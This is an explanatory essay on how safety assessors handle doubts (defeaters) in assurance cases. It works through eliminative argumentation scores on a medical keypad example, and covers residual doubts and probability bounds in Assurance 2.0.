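# How safety assessors decide which doubts to address and which to set aside

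## What a defeater is and why some are set aside

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some stated property. When the property is safety, engineers usually call this a safety case. Developers build the case partly to convince themselves, and regulators and other assessors read it when deciding whether the system may go into service. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) lists several standards that require such a case, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and EN 50126 for railways.

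Anyone who reads a safety case will think of more reasons to doubt it than there is time to check, so assessors set some aside. It is hard to tell a sound dismissal from one that leaves a serious problem unexamined.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) quotes this claim from a case for a drone's battery: "The battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight." Suppose the evidence is an invented test report on thirty flights of twenty minutes, all of which landed with 30 percent of the charge left. The inference from the report to the claim is that a drone that has made these flights with charge to spare will manage a planned flight of the same length. A full case arranges many such steps in a tree, where each claim supports the one above it, up to something like "the system is safe".

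### The three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or inference in an assurance case. For the battery claim, Gohar and colleagues give the defeater "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." The word comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who studied defeasible reasoning, in which arguments can rightly persuade us and still turn out to have a false conclusion when we learn more.

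In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) explain the three kinds of defeater using an example argument about a bird. The argument is that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, and it relies on the rule that birds can fly.

- A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim. Tweety is a penguin, so the conclusion is false.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat, so the premise that Tweety is a bird is false, and the argument has lost its footing whether or not Tweety flies.
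- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the inference. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a juvenile. The premise is true and the conclusion is now uncertain.

All three also apply to the drone. If a drone of the same type ran out of charge eighteen minutes into a planned flight, that rebuts the claim. If an uncalibrated monitor produced the charge readings in the report, that undermines the evidence. If the test pilots flew only in still air and the planned route runs into a headwind, that undercuts the step from the tests to the mission, although the battery might last anyway. An assessor who knows which part a doubt attacks can tell what would answer it; more test flights in still air, for example, would not resolve the doubt about the headwind.

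### Why nobody can investigate every doubt

In an earlier report, *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) write the general form of these arguments as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …". They attach some importance to the three dots, because nobody ever has the complete set of exceptions. Operating conditions change, and people use systems in ways the designers never imagined.

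Answers can also raise new doubts. A calibration certificate would deal with the doubt about the battery monitor, unless the certificate belongs to a different monitor. A serial number would settle that, unless someone copied it wrongly. The search for doubts is open to doubt as well. Diemert and colleagues observe that listing doubts only moves the question to whether the list is complete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the same regress in a review panel, where a reader who lacks confidence in the panel may also lack confidence in the sources of doubt it identified.

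The number of doubts to answer depends partly on how the author chose to argue. Goodenough and colleagues consider the claim that a tiny program, with four blocks of code and two possible paths through them, contains no glaring error. An author who argues block by block has four rebutting doubts to answer, while one who argues path by path has two. So a case that answers more doubts is not necessarily more thorough.

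In practice, the inventors of the method stop looking for doubts when further ones no longer seem credible to them. They would have to stop somewhere even without that rule. The drone researchers say that finding defeaters is labour-intensive, and investigating them takes up the same people's time. A team with forty working days and sixty doubts that need two days each can settle only twenty. If it takes the doubts in the order people raised them and the one that matters is number forty-five, the team will run out of time before reaching it, without anyone having decided to set it aside.

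Readers also have limited time, and a page of rebuttal for every idle worry makes the serious ones harder to find. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns against adding "unnecessary and disproportionate complexity" when addressing defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a standard form for documenting defeaters, describes "defeater hacking", in which a team picks, omits or misclassifies doubts to make the case look robust. It also warns that teams may spend their effort on low-impact issues and overlook systemic ones. Such a team could still produce a long record of answered doubts that looks honest.

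### Relevance, credibility and negligibility

Assessors can use three tests to justify leaving a doubt alone. Under the *relevance test*, they can set aside a doubt that would not weaken the claim, evidence or inference in question even if it were true. Under the *credibility test*, they can set aside a doubt if there is too little reason to think it might be true for it to deserve investigation. Under the *negligibility test*, they can set aside a doubt that may well be true but adds too little risk to matter.

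One doubt about the drone's test report is that the thirty flights used an earlier version of the flight software than the one on the drones now leaving the factory. Goodenough and colleagues include this kind of doubt in their 2012 list of typical defeaters for test results, and *Assurance 2.0* (2020) mentions a similar one, a test oracle (the means of deciding whether a test succeeded) evaluated against a previous version of the system.

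An assessor first checks whether the doubt is relevant to the claim. If the new software changed only the way it names log files, the doubt can be true without weakening the battery claim. If the update changed how the software drives the motors, the doubt is relevant, because motors use charge. The same doubt is irrelevant to the claim that the drone weighs less than two kilograms, whatever the update changed. The assessor can judge relevance before knowing which version flew, by reading the change notes and working out what the author uses the report to show.

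Now suppose the update did change the motor control. A report dated 3 March and a software release dated 17 March would give good reason to suspect that the old version flew. Goodenough and colleagues suggest reviewing configuration management, the procedures by which a firm keeps track of versions. If the flights came after the release, and the firm's technicians routinely load the newest version before a test, there is little reason for the doubt, and an assessor might reasonably set it aside even though it is relevant. The doubt would still not be refuted, since a technician can forget to load the new version, but a build number in the flight logs would show which version flew.

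Finally, suppose the old version did fly. The doubt is then relevant and true, but it may still be negligible. Measuring power consumption on the bench would help determine whether it is. The test flights used 70 percent of the charge. If the new software draws 1 percent more power, the same flight uses 70.7 percent and the drone lands with plenty left. If it draws 50 percent more, the flight needs 105 percent and the drone comes down early. Neither the release dates nor a general description of the change could distinguish these two cases.

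The tests interact because the credibility test ought to require less reason for a doubt as the possible harm rises. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, treat risk as likelihood multiplied by consequences, so an assessor who sets a doubt aside only because it is improbable has ignored the consequences. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the drone drops into an empty field may be tolerable, but the same chance over a crowded stadium probably isn't. Gohar and colleagues ask authors to assess likelihood, severity and impact, which at least makes it visible when someone has considered only likelihood.

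Some doubts are too vague for any of the tests. Gohar and colleagues complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work," and nobody can say what evidence would bear on that. A vague doubt can still lead to a good one, though. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, let a reviewer attach a note where something seems wrong. Someone must later either sharpen the note into a specific defeater or dismiss it as unwarranted. Bloomfield and colleagues' software assumes that a doubt affects the part of the argument it points to, and they leave it to people to judge whether it really does.

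### What can happen to a doubt

A defeater is *refuted* when argument or evidence has shown the doubt to be false. For example, a worry that the flight logs came from an old version of the software is refuted if the build number in the logs matches the current version. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping refuted defeaters in the case as commentary, since a later reader may well have the same worry.

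A *sustained* doubt is one that the evidence has shown to be true. The developers then have to change either the system or what they claim for it. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a system that occasionally fails at low temperatures. The developers can repair it, or restrict the claim to use above freezing and tell the user so. The drone's makers could repeat the flights with the new software.

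A doubt *accepted as residual* remains when the assessors judge the case, and they go ahead knowing about it. It may have been impossible to resolve, or it may have turned out to be true but small, like the extra 1 percent of power. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, requires a recorded justification for accepting the doubt.

A doubt is *set aside* when people drop it from further work without refuting it or carrying it forward as a residual doubt. For example, a reviewer asks about the software version, a colleague replies that the test team always uses the latest one, and the group moves on without checking. The colleague may be right, and the minutes may or may not mention the exchange.

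The first two outcomes are findings about whether the doubt is true. The other two are decisions about what to do with it, and either can be a good decision even when the truth is unknown. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that fully refuting a defeater can be tedious, and they let developers who are satisfied that it is false leave the refutation incomplete, add an explanation and mark the defeater as addressed. Whether such a doubt counts as refuted or as set aside with a reason depends on how good the explanation is, and later readers can check that only if the explanation was recorded.

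### The two errors, and why one is harder to see

An assessor can err by pursuing an idle doubt or by dropping a serious one. Pursuing an idle doubt wastes time and money and makes the safety case longer. People notice this error fairly quickly, because the investigation produces test results and meeting notes, a manager sees the bill, and everyone eventually learns that the worry was groundless.

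Dropping a serious doubt saves time in the short term, leaves no test results because nobody ran the test, and may make the case look better. In Clarissa, the software tool for Assurance 2.0, an argument step counts as sound by default, and a reviewer who disagrees attaches a defeater to it. One open defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, and the effect carries up the tree to the top claim, so the case cannot count as complete. To refute the defeater, someone must build an argument against it. If someone deletes it instead, the step looks exactly like one that nobody ever questioned. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to record doubts and how they resolved them. This solves the problem only if developers do it. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* warns against hiding deficits to make an assurance case look better.

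Developers who sincerely believe that their system is safe tend to find doubts about it unconvincing, which is why confirmation bias is such a common concern in this literature. If they don't write down why they dismissed a doubt, reviewers can't tell a correct dismissal from a disastrous one. Gohar and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the justifications in defeater analysis often stay implicit, and they regard openness as especially important when someone dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then audit the reasoning.

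Accidents eventually expose some of the serious doubts that people dismissed, but these are a skewed sample of all dismissals. No inquiry revisits the doubts that an assessor dismissed correctly, so the published record makes dismissals look worse than they are on average. It also makes the one warning that mattered look clearer than it did among all the others at the time. Accident-free operation creates the opposite bias. A system can run for years with a serious doubt unresolved, and the longer it runs without an accident, the more the dismissal looks like good judgement.

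## The medical keypad example in eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and then eliminating them. An engineer draws each doubt on a diagram called a confidence map, next to the claim, evidence or inference it applies to. Readers can then see which doubts the engineer thought of and which are still open.

Goodenough and colleagues presented the confidence map in their 2013 paper with an example about a medical device. Staff enter the device's settings on a keypad, and different users might interpret the same key marking differently. The example is hypothetical, so nobody can look up whether the doubts it leaves open ever harmed a patient, but it is small enough to check step by step.

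### How two doubts become six

The conventional assurance case for the keypad supports the claim that the markings are unambiguous with only two pieces of evidence. A design review found no ambiguities, and logs of the keypad in use contain no user errors.

The map starts with two reasons to doubt the claim. Experts might find markings that are ambiguous under certain operating conditions, or users might make entry errors that investigators trace to the markings. The review results and the logs seem to rule out both. The map then adds six more specific doubts about what would make the review or the logs worthless, or too weak to support the claim.

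| Evidence | Specific doubt | Status in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | The experts reviewed a design other than the current one | Eliminated |
| Design review | The review process was deficient | Eliminated |
| User logs | The logs are inaccurate | Eliminated |
| User logs | There were too few trials to meet every situation that would expose an ambiguity | Eliminated |
| User logs | The users were atypical | Open |
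| User logs | The usage conditions were atypical | Open |

The map contains eight doubts, but the paper counts only the six specific ones. These replaced the two general ones, so counting all eight would count the same worries twice.

Both open doubts undercut the step from the logs to the claim. Suppose one key is marked C, and the nurses in the trials knew from years of using the previous model that C means "clear". A temporary nurse might take it for "confirm". The logs would accurately show no errors, however many trials the team ran with the experienced nurses, but the marking would still be ambiguous. The usage conditions raise a similar problem if the trials took place in a bright room and the night staff work in dim light.

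The conventional case relies on the same logs, so it has the same gap, but nothing in it would prompt a reader to ask who the users were. The best argument for eliminative argumentation is that it does prompt this question. A team that sees the two open doubts also knows roughly how to address them. For example, it could compare the trial participants with the staff who will use the device, or run some trials on a ward at night.

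### What 4|6 means

The claim's score is 4|6, read as "four out of six". A score is written i|n, where n is the number of specific doubts and i is the number eliminated. For the inference from the logs alone, the score is 1|3.

A score of 4|6 means that assessors have eliminated four of the six doubts they identified about the markings. It does not mean there is a 67 percent chance that the markings are unambiguous, because the score counts doubts and does not measure how likely the claim is to be true. If the score were 0|6, nobody would have eliminated any of the doubts yet, but the markings might still be perfectly clear. The score also can't be reduced to 2|3 like a fraction, because 4|6 leaves two doubts open and 2|3 leaves only one.

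The 2012 report by Goodenough and colleagues uses the tiny program with four blocks of code to show how much the two measures can differ. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a glaring error. Before any test, the probability that the whole program is free of such errors is 0.999 to the fourth power, or about 0.996. One successful test that runs through three of the blocks raises this only to 0.999, but it raises the score from 0|4 to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the score here because it explains why the test should make anyone more confident. They accept that people also want to know how likely a system is to be safe, so they put that probability into the claim itself, as in "The system is safe with 99.99% probability," and then count the doubts about that claim.

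The score also depends on how the argument's writer divides up the doubts. The same test scores 3|4 if the doubts are listed block by block and 1|2 if they are listed path by path. One doubt is left either way, and the authors warn against treating 3|4 as the better result. In the 2013 paper they say that the second number "is not so interesting" and that readers should look at the doubts that remain, of which there are two for the keypad.

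### Who decides that a doubt needs no more work

A critic could keep questioning the four eliminations forever. In practice, the questioning stops when a claim or defeater is judged "sufficiently obvious that no further doubts are credible", and a shaded circle marks that point on the map.

For instance, the authors eliminate the doubt about the review process by claiming that the review followed accepted practices for reviewing human-computer interaction. They mark this claim with a circle to show that they raise no further doubts about it. Someone could still ask which practices these were, or whether any reviewer had worked on a ward, but the authors judge that the answers would add no confidence.

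The person drawing the map applies a credibility test to decide when to stop. Reviewers can suggest further doubts, but the paper does not require anyone else to agree before that person adds a circle. A developer who draws the map therefore decides which doubts about their own product are worth pursuing.

The circle records only that someone stopped at this point, not who or why. It would look the same whether an engineer had spent a week reading the minutes of the design review or had assumed that the company's reviews are always fine.

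The published map shows even less support for eliminating the other three doubts. No claim or evidence appears beneath them, such as a version number showing that the experts reviewed the current design. That is understandable in a four-page paper meant only to illustrate a notation. In a real case, a reviewer would have to ask the author what justified each elimination, and would have no way to find out if the author had left the company.

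A 2015 report by the same authors made the notation somewhat more precise. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, a NASA review of the method, describes two marks from that report. "OK" on an inference means that the inference is a tautology, so no exception to it is possible. "Assumed OK" means that the argument's author has reached a point where "positing a new doubt seems unproductive". The marks let a reader see which branches end in logic and which end in judgement. They would not change much for the keypad, where every branch ends in judgement.

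"Unproductive" may also be a looser standard than "not credible". The doubt about night staff is credible, but a team with no budget for another trial could call it unproductive to pursue.

### Getting from 4|6 to 4|4 without any evidence

Suppose an assessor decides that neither of the two open doubts is credible, because nurses all get similar training and one ward is much like another. The assessor deletes both doubts from the map without anyone running another trial or checking who took part in the earlier ones. The score changes from 4|6 to 4|4, which in eliminative argumentation means total confidence, since no identified doubt remains.

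The assessor could also have left the doubts on the map and closed each with a shaded circle. The score would then be 6|6, again without any new evidence. If the team had done the work to eliminate both doubts, the score would also be 6|6. In all three cases the number of remaining doubts, which the paper tells readers to watch, falls from two to zero, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone investigated the doubts or just dismissed them.

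The deletion also changes the score of a larger claim, that the design prevents entry errors. The claim about markings is one of three that support it. The other two concern pressing several keys at once and key "bounce", where one press registers twice. Under the 2012 report's rule, an author adds up the scores of the supporting claims, counting any shared doubt only once, and then adds the doubts that apply only to the larger claim. Suppose the other two claims score 3|3 and 2|2, and one doubt about the larger claim remains open, that the team may have missed some kind of keypad error. The larger claim scores 9|12 before the deletion and 9|10 after it, so a manager who reads only the top of the map sees one open doubt instead of three.

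The authors would probably reply that this is true of all assurance work. They say that people at some point decide they have dealt with enough doubts and move on, and that their approach only makes this "more explicit and reviewable".

That reply works for the circles. A reviewer can see on the map that the doubt about atypical users is closed with nothing beneath it, and can ask why. The reviewer can also compare it with neighbouring doubts, but only because they are on the map too. One of the four eliminated doubts is that there were too few trials to meet every situation that would expose an ambiguity. If the trials did meet every such situation, they must have included the relevant unusual conditions, and the doubt about usage conditions should not still be open. Either the doubt about too few trials was closed too early, or closing it meant something narrower, perhaps that there were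 enough trials for these particular users and conditions.

It fails when a doubt is deleted. The reviewer of the 4|4 map sees only one doubt attached to the inference from the logs, about the number of trials, and it is closed. The reviewer might still think of atypical users, but could have done so just as well with the conventional case. An earlier version of the map would reveal the deletion if somebody had kept one and the reviewer thought to compare the two. The 2013 paper has no rule about keeping deleted doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues' advice to keep refuted defeaters as commentary would help if people also followed it for doubts they had set aside without refuting.

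A reasonable argument for leaving some doubts off the map is that an author could otherwise add trivial ones and easily eliminate them, turning 4|6 into 40|42. Graydon quotes a 2013 workshop paper by the same three authors that tries to prevent this. They compare low-impact defeaters to hazards that are extremely unlikely and would do hardly any harm. A developer would not list such hazards in a safety case to claim credit for dealing with them, and should leave out low-impact defeaters for the same reason. This avoids inflating the score, but it means that someone applies the negligibility test before drawing the map, and reviewers can't see how. A separate list of excluded doubts, with a sentence explaining each exclusion, would let reviewers see the reasons without counting those doubts in the score.

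Writing the sentence would also test the assessor's ruling. If the trial users were a random sample of the nurses on the wards that will use the device, that is good evidence that they were typical. It therefore belongs on the map under the doubt, which it would eliminate in the ordinary way. "Nurses all get similar training" looks much weaker once someone has to write it there, because training on the older model might have hidden the problem.

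### Changing the claim so that the doubt no longer matters

An author can also accept a doubt and narrow the claim. For the system that fails at low temperatures, the 2012 report gives "really only two choices", repairing the system or restricting the claim to use above freezing. The test failure is still real, but it is irrelevant to the restricted claim, which doesn't cover freezing temperatures.

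*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) adds two options. A developer can challenge the contrary evidence, for instance by showing that a reported error was not an error, or can accept the evidence and the reduced confidence that results. Narrowing the claim is attractive by comparison because it costs less than a repair and leaves no doubt open.

Whether this restriction is legitimate depends on where the system is used. If it is used in a heated building, the restricted claim still covers all of its actual use. If it is used outdoors in Norway, somebody will switch it on in January whatever the manual says. The restricted claim would still be true, but it wouldn't establish whether the system is safe in use. The doubt has moved from "the system fails in the cold" to "people will use the system in the cold", which bears on the larger claim that the system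 is safe where people actually use it. Narrowing the lower claim but leaving the larger one unchanged hides the doubt without removing it. A sensor that prevents the system from starting below freezing would address the doubt much better than a line in the manual.

The new boundary needs evidence too. If all the failures happened at minus five degrees and nobody tested between minus five and ten, then "above freezing" is a guess.

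For the keypad, the author could claim only that the markings are unambiguous to users like those in the trials, working in similar conditions. Both open doubts would then be irrelevant to the claim, and the map would show 4|4, this time with better justification. But the larger claim is about entry errors in general. To support it, the hospital would have to keep everyone else away from the keypad, which requires knowing what "like those in the trials" means. A user can check with a thermometer whether it is below freezing, but a ward manager has no comparable way to check whether tonight's temporary nurse is a typical user. The restriction would be easier to enforce if it named something the manager can check, such as completion of a training course on the device, but the team would then have to show that the course removes the ambiguity.

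### Doubts that differ in likelihood and importance

All the scores so far treat every doubt as equal, which the 2012 report acknowledges is a defect. Its example is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. His parents may have been foreigners there, or he may have renounced his citizenship, and the first is more likely than the second. The report says the score "really should account for relative defeater likelihood or importance" and promises to address this in a future report.

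Graydon gives a more extreme example, with two doubts about a software test report. The testers might have tested the wrong version of the software, or random memory errors might have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Nobody can rule out the second doubt, but it is close to absurd, and it adds one to the count just as the first does. A case that had eliminated only the wrong-version doubt would be clearly stronger than one that had eliminated only the memory-error doubt, but both would score 1|2. Similarly, the keypad map would still score 4|6 if the open doubts were the ones about inaccurate logs and an outdated design.

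The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose work eliminative argumentation draws on, avoided this problem by putting the tests in order. Graydon explains that in Cohen's scheme the tests most likely to expose a false hypothesis come first, and each test repeats the conditions of the earlier ones and adds a new one. A score of 4|6 therefore means that the hypothesis survived the four most demanding sources of doubt. The score is a rank, so it makes no sense to add scores together.

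The order of the doubts would greatly affect the keypad claim's rank. If experience showed that unusual users most often expose ambiguous markings, the test with those users would come first. The claim has not passed that test, so it would rank 0|6, even though four other doubts have been eliminated. If the two open doubts came last, it would rank 4|6. Graydon concedes that safety engineers may have no good data for choosing such an order, and that making them assess doubts in a fixed sequence would be a substantial burden.

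*Eliminative Argumentation: A Basis for Arguing Confidence in System Properties*, a 2015 report, does not resolve the problem. Judging by the passages Graydon quotes, it still treats 2|3 as more support for a claim than 1|3, which makes sense only if the doubts matter about equally. It repeats the advice to concentrate on the doubts that remain, and it leaves the choice of a method for calculating confidence to later work. It also assumes that developers will not choose their doubts to produce a misleading score. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts. He allows that differences in importance might not matter much in practice, but in 2016 he knew of no study that had checked. BlackBerry QNX, an operating-system maker that used the approach for a 2018 certification, still describes it as "not quantitative".

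The 2013 workshop paper argued that weights are "not essential" because developers leave out the low-impact doubts anyway. Leaving them out would narrow the range of importance among the doubts on the map, but would not make them equally important. It also relies on the developer to judge importance correctly before anyone else has seen the list.

*Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, July 2015) shows how doubts can be weighed when a good model is available. It considers a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a right angle between them. Pythagoras' theorem gives exactly 5 for the third side, but the measurements may be slightly off. The example allows an error of 0.02 in each measured side and one degree in the angle, each with 99 percent confidence. The claim is that the third side is within 0.02 of 5 with 99 percent confidence, but the calculation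 supports it with only 66 percent. The calculation also shows which of the three doubts matters most, whereas a count would treat them as equal. An error of one degree changes the third side by about 0.04, while an error of 0.02 in either measured side changes it by less than 0.02, so measuring the angle better would improve the case most.

They say they were fortunate to have such a calculation. No comparable formula relates a nurse's experience or the lighting on a ward to the rate of keying errors, so the keypad team would have to estimate the importance of its two open doubts by judgement, or watch some temporary nurses use the keypad at night and count the mistakes.

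## Residual doubts in Assurance 2.0

The keypad team could see its two open doubts, but it could not tell from the score of 4|6 whether the device could go into service anyway. Assurance 2.0 lets developers stop when they are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy, a standard that Bloomfield and Rushby call *indefeasibility*. Some doubts can stay open, as long as someone has identified them and written down why they would not change the decision.

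### A third fault in a system built for two

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can tolerate two faults, which past experience suggests is enough for any mission. This could be a flight control system with five sensors that needs three to work. Its safety case splits the claim that the system stays safe when sensors fail into three smaller claims, covering no faults, one fault and two faults.

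A reviewer who feels uneasy about the split attaches a vague doubt to it and later refines the doubt into a defeater, the claim that the argument leaves out three or more faults. This defeater undercuts the inference because the system could fail even if all three smaller claims were true. Someone then investigates and records the findings beneath the defeater as a small argument called a subcase.

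If the reviewer overlooked a branch of the case showing that the system shuts down safely after a third fault, the developers can refute the defeater by pointing to that branch. If there is no such branch, the investigation sustains the defeater, and the developers have to change the system or the argument. They could add a safe shutdown, but an aircraft can't switch off its controls in mid-air. Adding a sixth sensor would raise the same question about a fourth fault. So they may decide to accept the doubt as residual.

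They need a good reason to accept it. If they have records of 2,000 missions, none with more than two faults, a statistician would conclude only that the rate of missions with a third fault is probably below three in 2,000, or about one in 670. At that rate, a fleet flying 1,000 missions a year could have a third fault once or twice a year. The developers would do better to use failure rates for the individual sensors, along with evidence that ice or a bad batch could not disable several at once.

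The developers could instead have stated in the case an assumption that no more than two faults will occur, and attached a probability to it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to keep the defeater and mark it as residual, because this acknowledges the concern more explicitly. Someone skimming the case could easily mistake the assumption for an established fact about the sensors.

### How the software treats each outcome

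Clarissa, the software tool for Assurance 2.0, gives every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. Each defeater also contains a claim, so it gets a value too, which determines what happens to the claim the defeater challenges.

| State of the third-fault doubt | Value of the defeater | Effect on the claim it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Raised but not investigated | Unsupported | Becomes unsupported |
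| Sustained | True | Becomes unsupported |
| Refuted | False | Same as if the defeater were absent |
| Accepted as residual | False | Same as if the defeater were absent |

A sustained defeater makes the claim unsupported rather than false, because the possibility of a third fault casts doubt on the system's safety without proving that it is unsafe. An unfinished investigation has the same effect. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. The claim is that the light is fine because the bulb, switch and wiring all work, and the defeater is that any of them might soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED resolves the doubt about the bulb, but nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the claim remains unsupported.

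Refuting a doubt and accepting it have the same effect on the case because Clarissa treats the doubt as "false" either way. Developers refute a doubt by showing that it is false. When they accept a doubt, such as that a third sensor might fail, everyone still agrees that it could happen, and Clarissa assigns it "false" only to evaluate the rest of the case without it.

An accepted doubt has no subcase, so the case can close on a written justification alone. Bloomfield and colleagues want this text to show that the risk is tolerable, considering both likelihood and impact. But the software's logical check does not assess the text, so the case would close with either ten pages of sensor failure data or the words "very unlikely in practice".

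People also have to judge whether a defeater affects the credibility or relevance of its target. If the reviewer had attached the third-fault defeater to a claim about the colour of the cockpit lights, the software would still have marked that claim unsupported.

Under the rules in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a reviewer who finds the justification for a residual doubt weak can challenge it with a defeater. The residual doubt and the claim it originally attacked then both become unsupported. The case stays open until someone answers the reviewer.

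Some of these rules were only designs when they were published. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in May 2024 that Clarissa did not yet support reasoning with refutations.

### Which doubts can stay open

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by the part of the argument that might be wrong.

- *Deductiveness doubts* concern gaps between the supporting claims and the conclusion. The third fault is one, because the supporting claims cover only up to two.
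- *Evidential doubts* concern the evidence. For example, static analysis tools examine a program's code without running it and often raise false alarms. People have to review the alarms, and they may dismiss a real bug.
- *Interior doubts* concern a reasoning step that seems logically complete but may not apply to this system.

An interior doubt can sometimes stay open if the only problem is an unconvincing written justification for the step. But if the developers suspect the step itself is wrong, they have to investigate and eliminate the doubt.

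Evidential doubts are easy to lose track of. A developer could allow for fallible reviewers by slightly lowering the confidence in each piece of evidence that relies on review. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this would obscure a shared weakness by spreading it across many separate steps. They see merit in recording the weakness once, as a doubt about this type of evidence, so that someone considers its total effect.

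To accept a doubt, developers must show that its risk, assuming the worst consequences, falls well below a threshold. For now, experts set the threshold and estimate the risk as best they can. The authors hope that historical data and cautious probability models will eventually help.

In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby word the test slightly differently. Developers must consider how likely they are to be wrong in treating the doubt as residual, and how bad the consequences could be. This test is better because it also covers mistakes in the justification. For example, if the sensor records all came from a fleet that flies in mild weather, the estimated rate of third faults would be far too low for a fleet in the Arctic, however careful the calculation.

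The method then grades doubts by severity. A doubt is *significant* if its risk alone exceeds the threshold, and developers must eliminate or mitigate it. A doubt is *minor* if its risk is below the threshold but many like it might together exceed it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 human-reviewed static analysis alarms might be acceptable, but not 100. A class of minor doubts is *manageable* if its total risk stays below the threshold. Doubts are *negligible* if even a large number of them would not matter, as with warnings about coding style. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment.

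### How small doubts add up

Bloomfield and Rushby also derive an upper limit on the probability that a claim C is false, given the doubts that remain. They call an argument *deductive* if the truth of its supporting claims would guarantee the conclusion. C can be false whether or not the argument is deductive, so its probability of being false has two parts:

P(not C) = P(not C | deductive) × P(deductive) + P(not C | not deductive) × P(not deductive)

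The vertical bar means "given that". Nobody knows how often the claim would turn out false if the argument had a gap, so the authors assume the worst and set P(not C | not deductive) to 1. They also set P(deductive) to 1, which can only make the total larger. This leaves:

P(not C) ≤ P(not C | deductive) + P(not deductive)

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument has a gap and a 2 percent chance that the claim is false even if there is no gap. The bound is then 3 percent. If a gap made the claim false only half the time, the exact figure would be 2.48 percent, so the bound is slightly pessimistic.

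If the pieces of a deductive argument fit together, which the software checks, its conclusion can be false only if some of its evidence or reasoning is wrong. So P(not C | deductive) depends only on the evidential and interior doubts, while P(not deductive) represents the deductiveness doubts. The probability that C is false is therefore at most the sum of all three kinds of doubt.

A case might have twelve residual doubts, each with a 0.5 percent chance of being true and making the claim false. A team that accepts any doubt below 1 percent would accept all twelve, but the probability that the claim is false could be as high as 6 percent, six times its limit for a single doubt. The probability is about 5.8 percent if the doubts are independent, and 0.5 percent if they share a single cause and are either all true or all false. A team that doesn't know how its doubts are related should plan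 for 6 percent.

A few percentage points of doubt can matter a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the software in a commercial aircraft may be allowed no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, so engineers also rely partly on reasons to believe, before the tests, that the software has no critical faults. If they are 95 percent confident of this, a period of testing without failures lets them expect a further period about ten times as long without critical failures. The twelve doubts would undermine that calculation, because a case that allows a 6 percent chance of a critical fault can't support 95 percent confidence that there are none.

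The severity levels reveal this problem only if someone adds up the right doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to assess the cumulative impact of minor doubts, but they define "manageable" for each class separately. If the twelve doubts belong to twelve different classes, each class totals 0.5 percent and counts as manageable, so a careful team would also add the class totals together.

Doubts can be harder to add up when their consequences vary. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a self-driving car whose vision system misreads some scenes. Each cause may be rare, yet together they could make the system fail quite often. But if the system misreads a single video frame and reads the frames before and after it correctly, the error may have no effect. A long list of such errors could therefore be harmless, but the team would have to check how each one affects the car to find out.

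The bound also includes only the doubts that someone has identified, so it improves when someone deletes one, as the keypad score does. Without six of the twelve doubts, the bound would be 3 percent.

### Objections to accepting residual doubts

One objection is that the method makes a system look safer by leaving out reasons to think it isn't. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this themselves, observing that "we achieve confidence in the absence of faults by ignoring the remaining doubts". They reply that developers may ignore a doubt only if its risk is insignificant. In their 2024 paper, they add that developers must justify ignoring doubts.

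This reply works fairly well for the sensors, because engineers can measure how often sensors fail and simulate what happens when three fail at once. It works less well for static analysis. The paper acknowledges that the consequences of a wrongly dismissed alarm are very hard to determine, and that it may only be possible to collect statistics on how often reviewers make mistakes. Without some limit on the consequences, nobody can show that the risk is below the threshold. The paper suggests assuming that every dismissed alarm is a real bug and, if the total is then too high, using a better theorem prover or a different kind of analysis. A team that follows this advice would reduce the doubt rather than just accept it.

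Another objection is that indefeasibility depends on which doubts are "credible", and people decide that by judgement. One engineer may think it absurd that ice could block three sensors at once, while another may have seen it happen. Bloomfield and Rushby don't claim to remove judgement, but they want developers to generate doubts deliberately and they let evaluators add their own. If the two sides disagree about a defeater, each can build a subcase for its view. The evaluators finish by writing a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision.

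All this makes disagreements easier to see, but it can't help with a doubt that nobody thinks of. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, shares the worry about confirmation bias but expects more from improving how people develop safety cases than from new notations or tools. For example, a team that asked a maintenance engineer how sensors actually fail might hear about the ice early enough to change the design.

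Evaluators may also never see the doubts that the developers have resolved. Bloomfield and Rushby call it "desirable" to keep these doubts in the case as comments, but they don't require it, so developers can submit the case without those comments.

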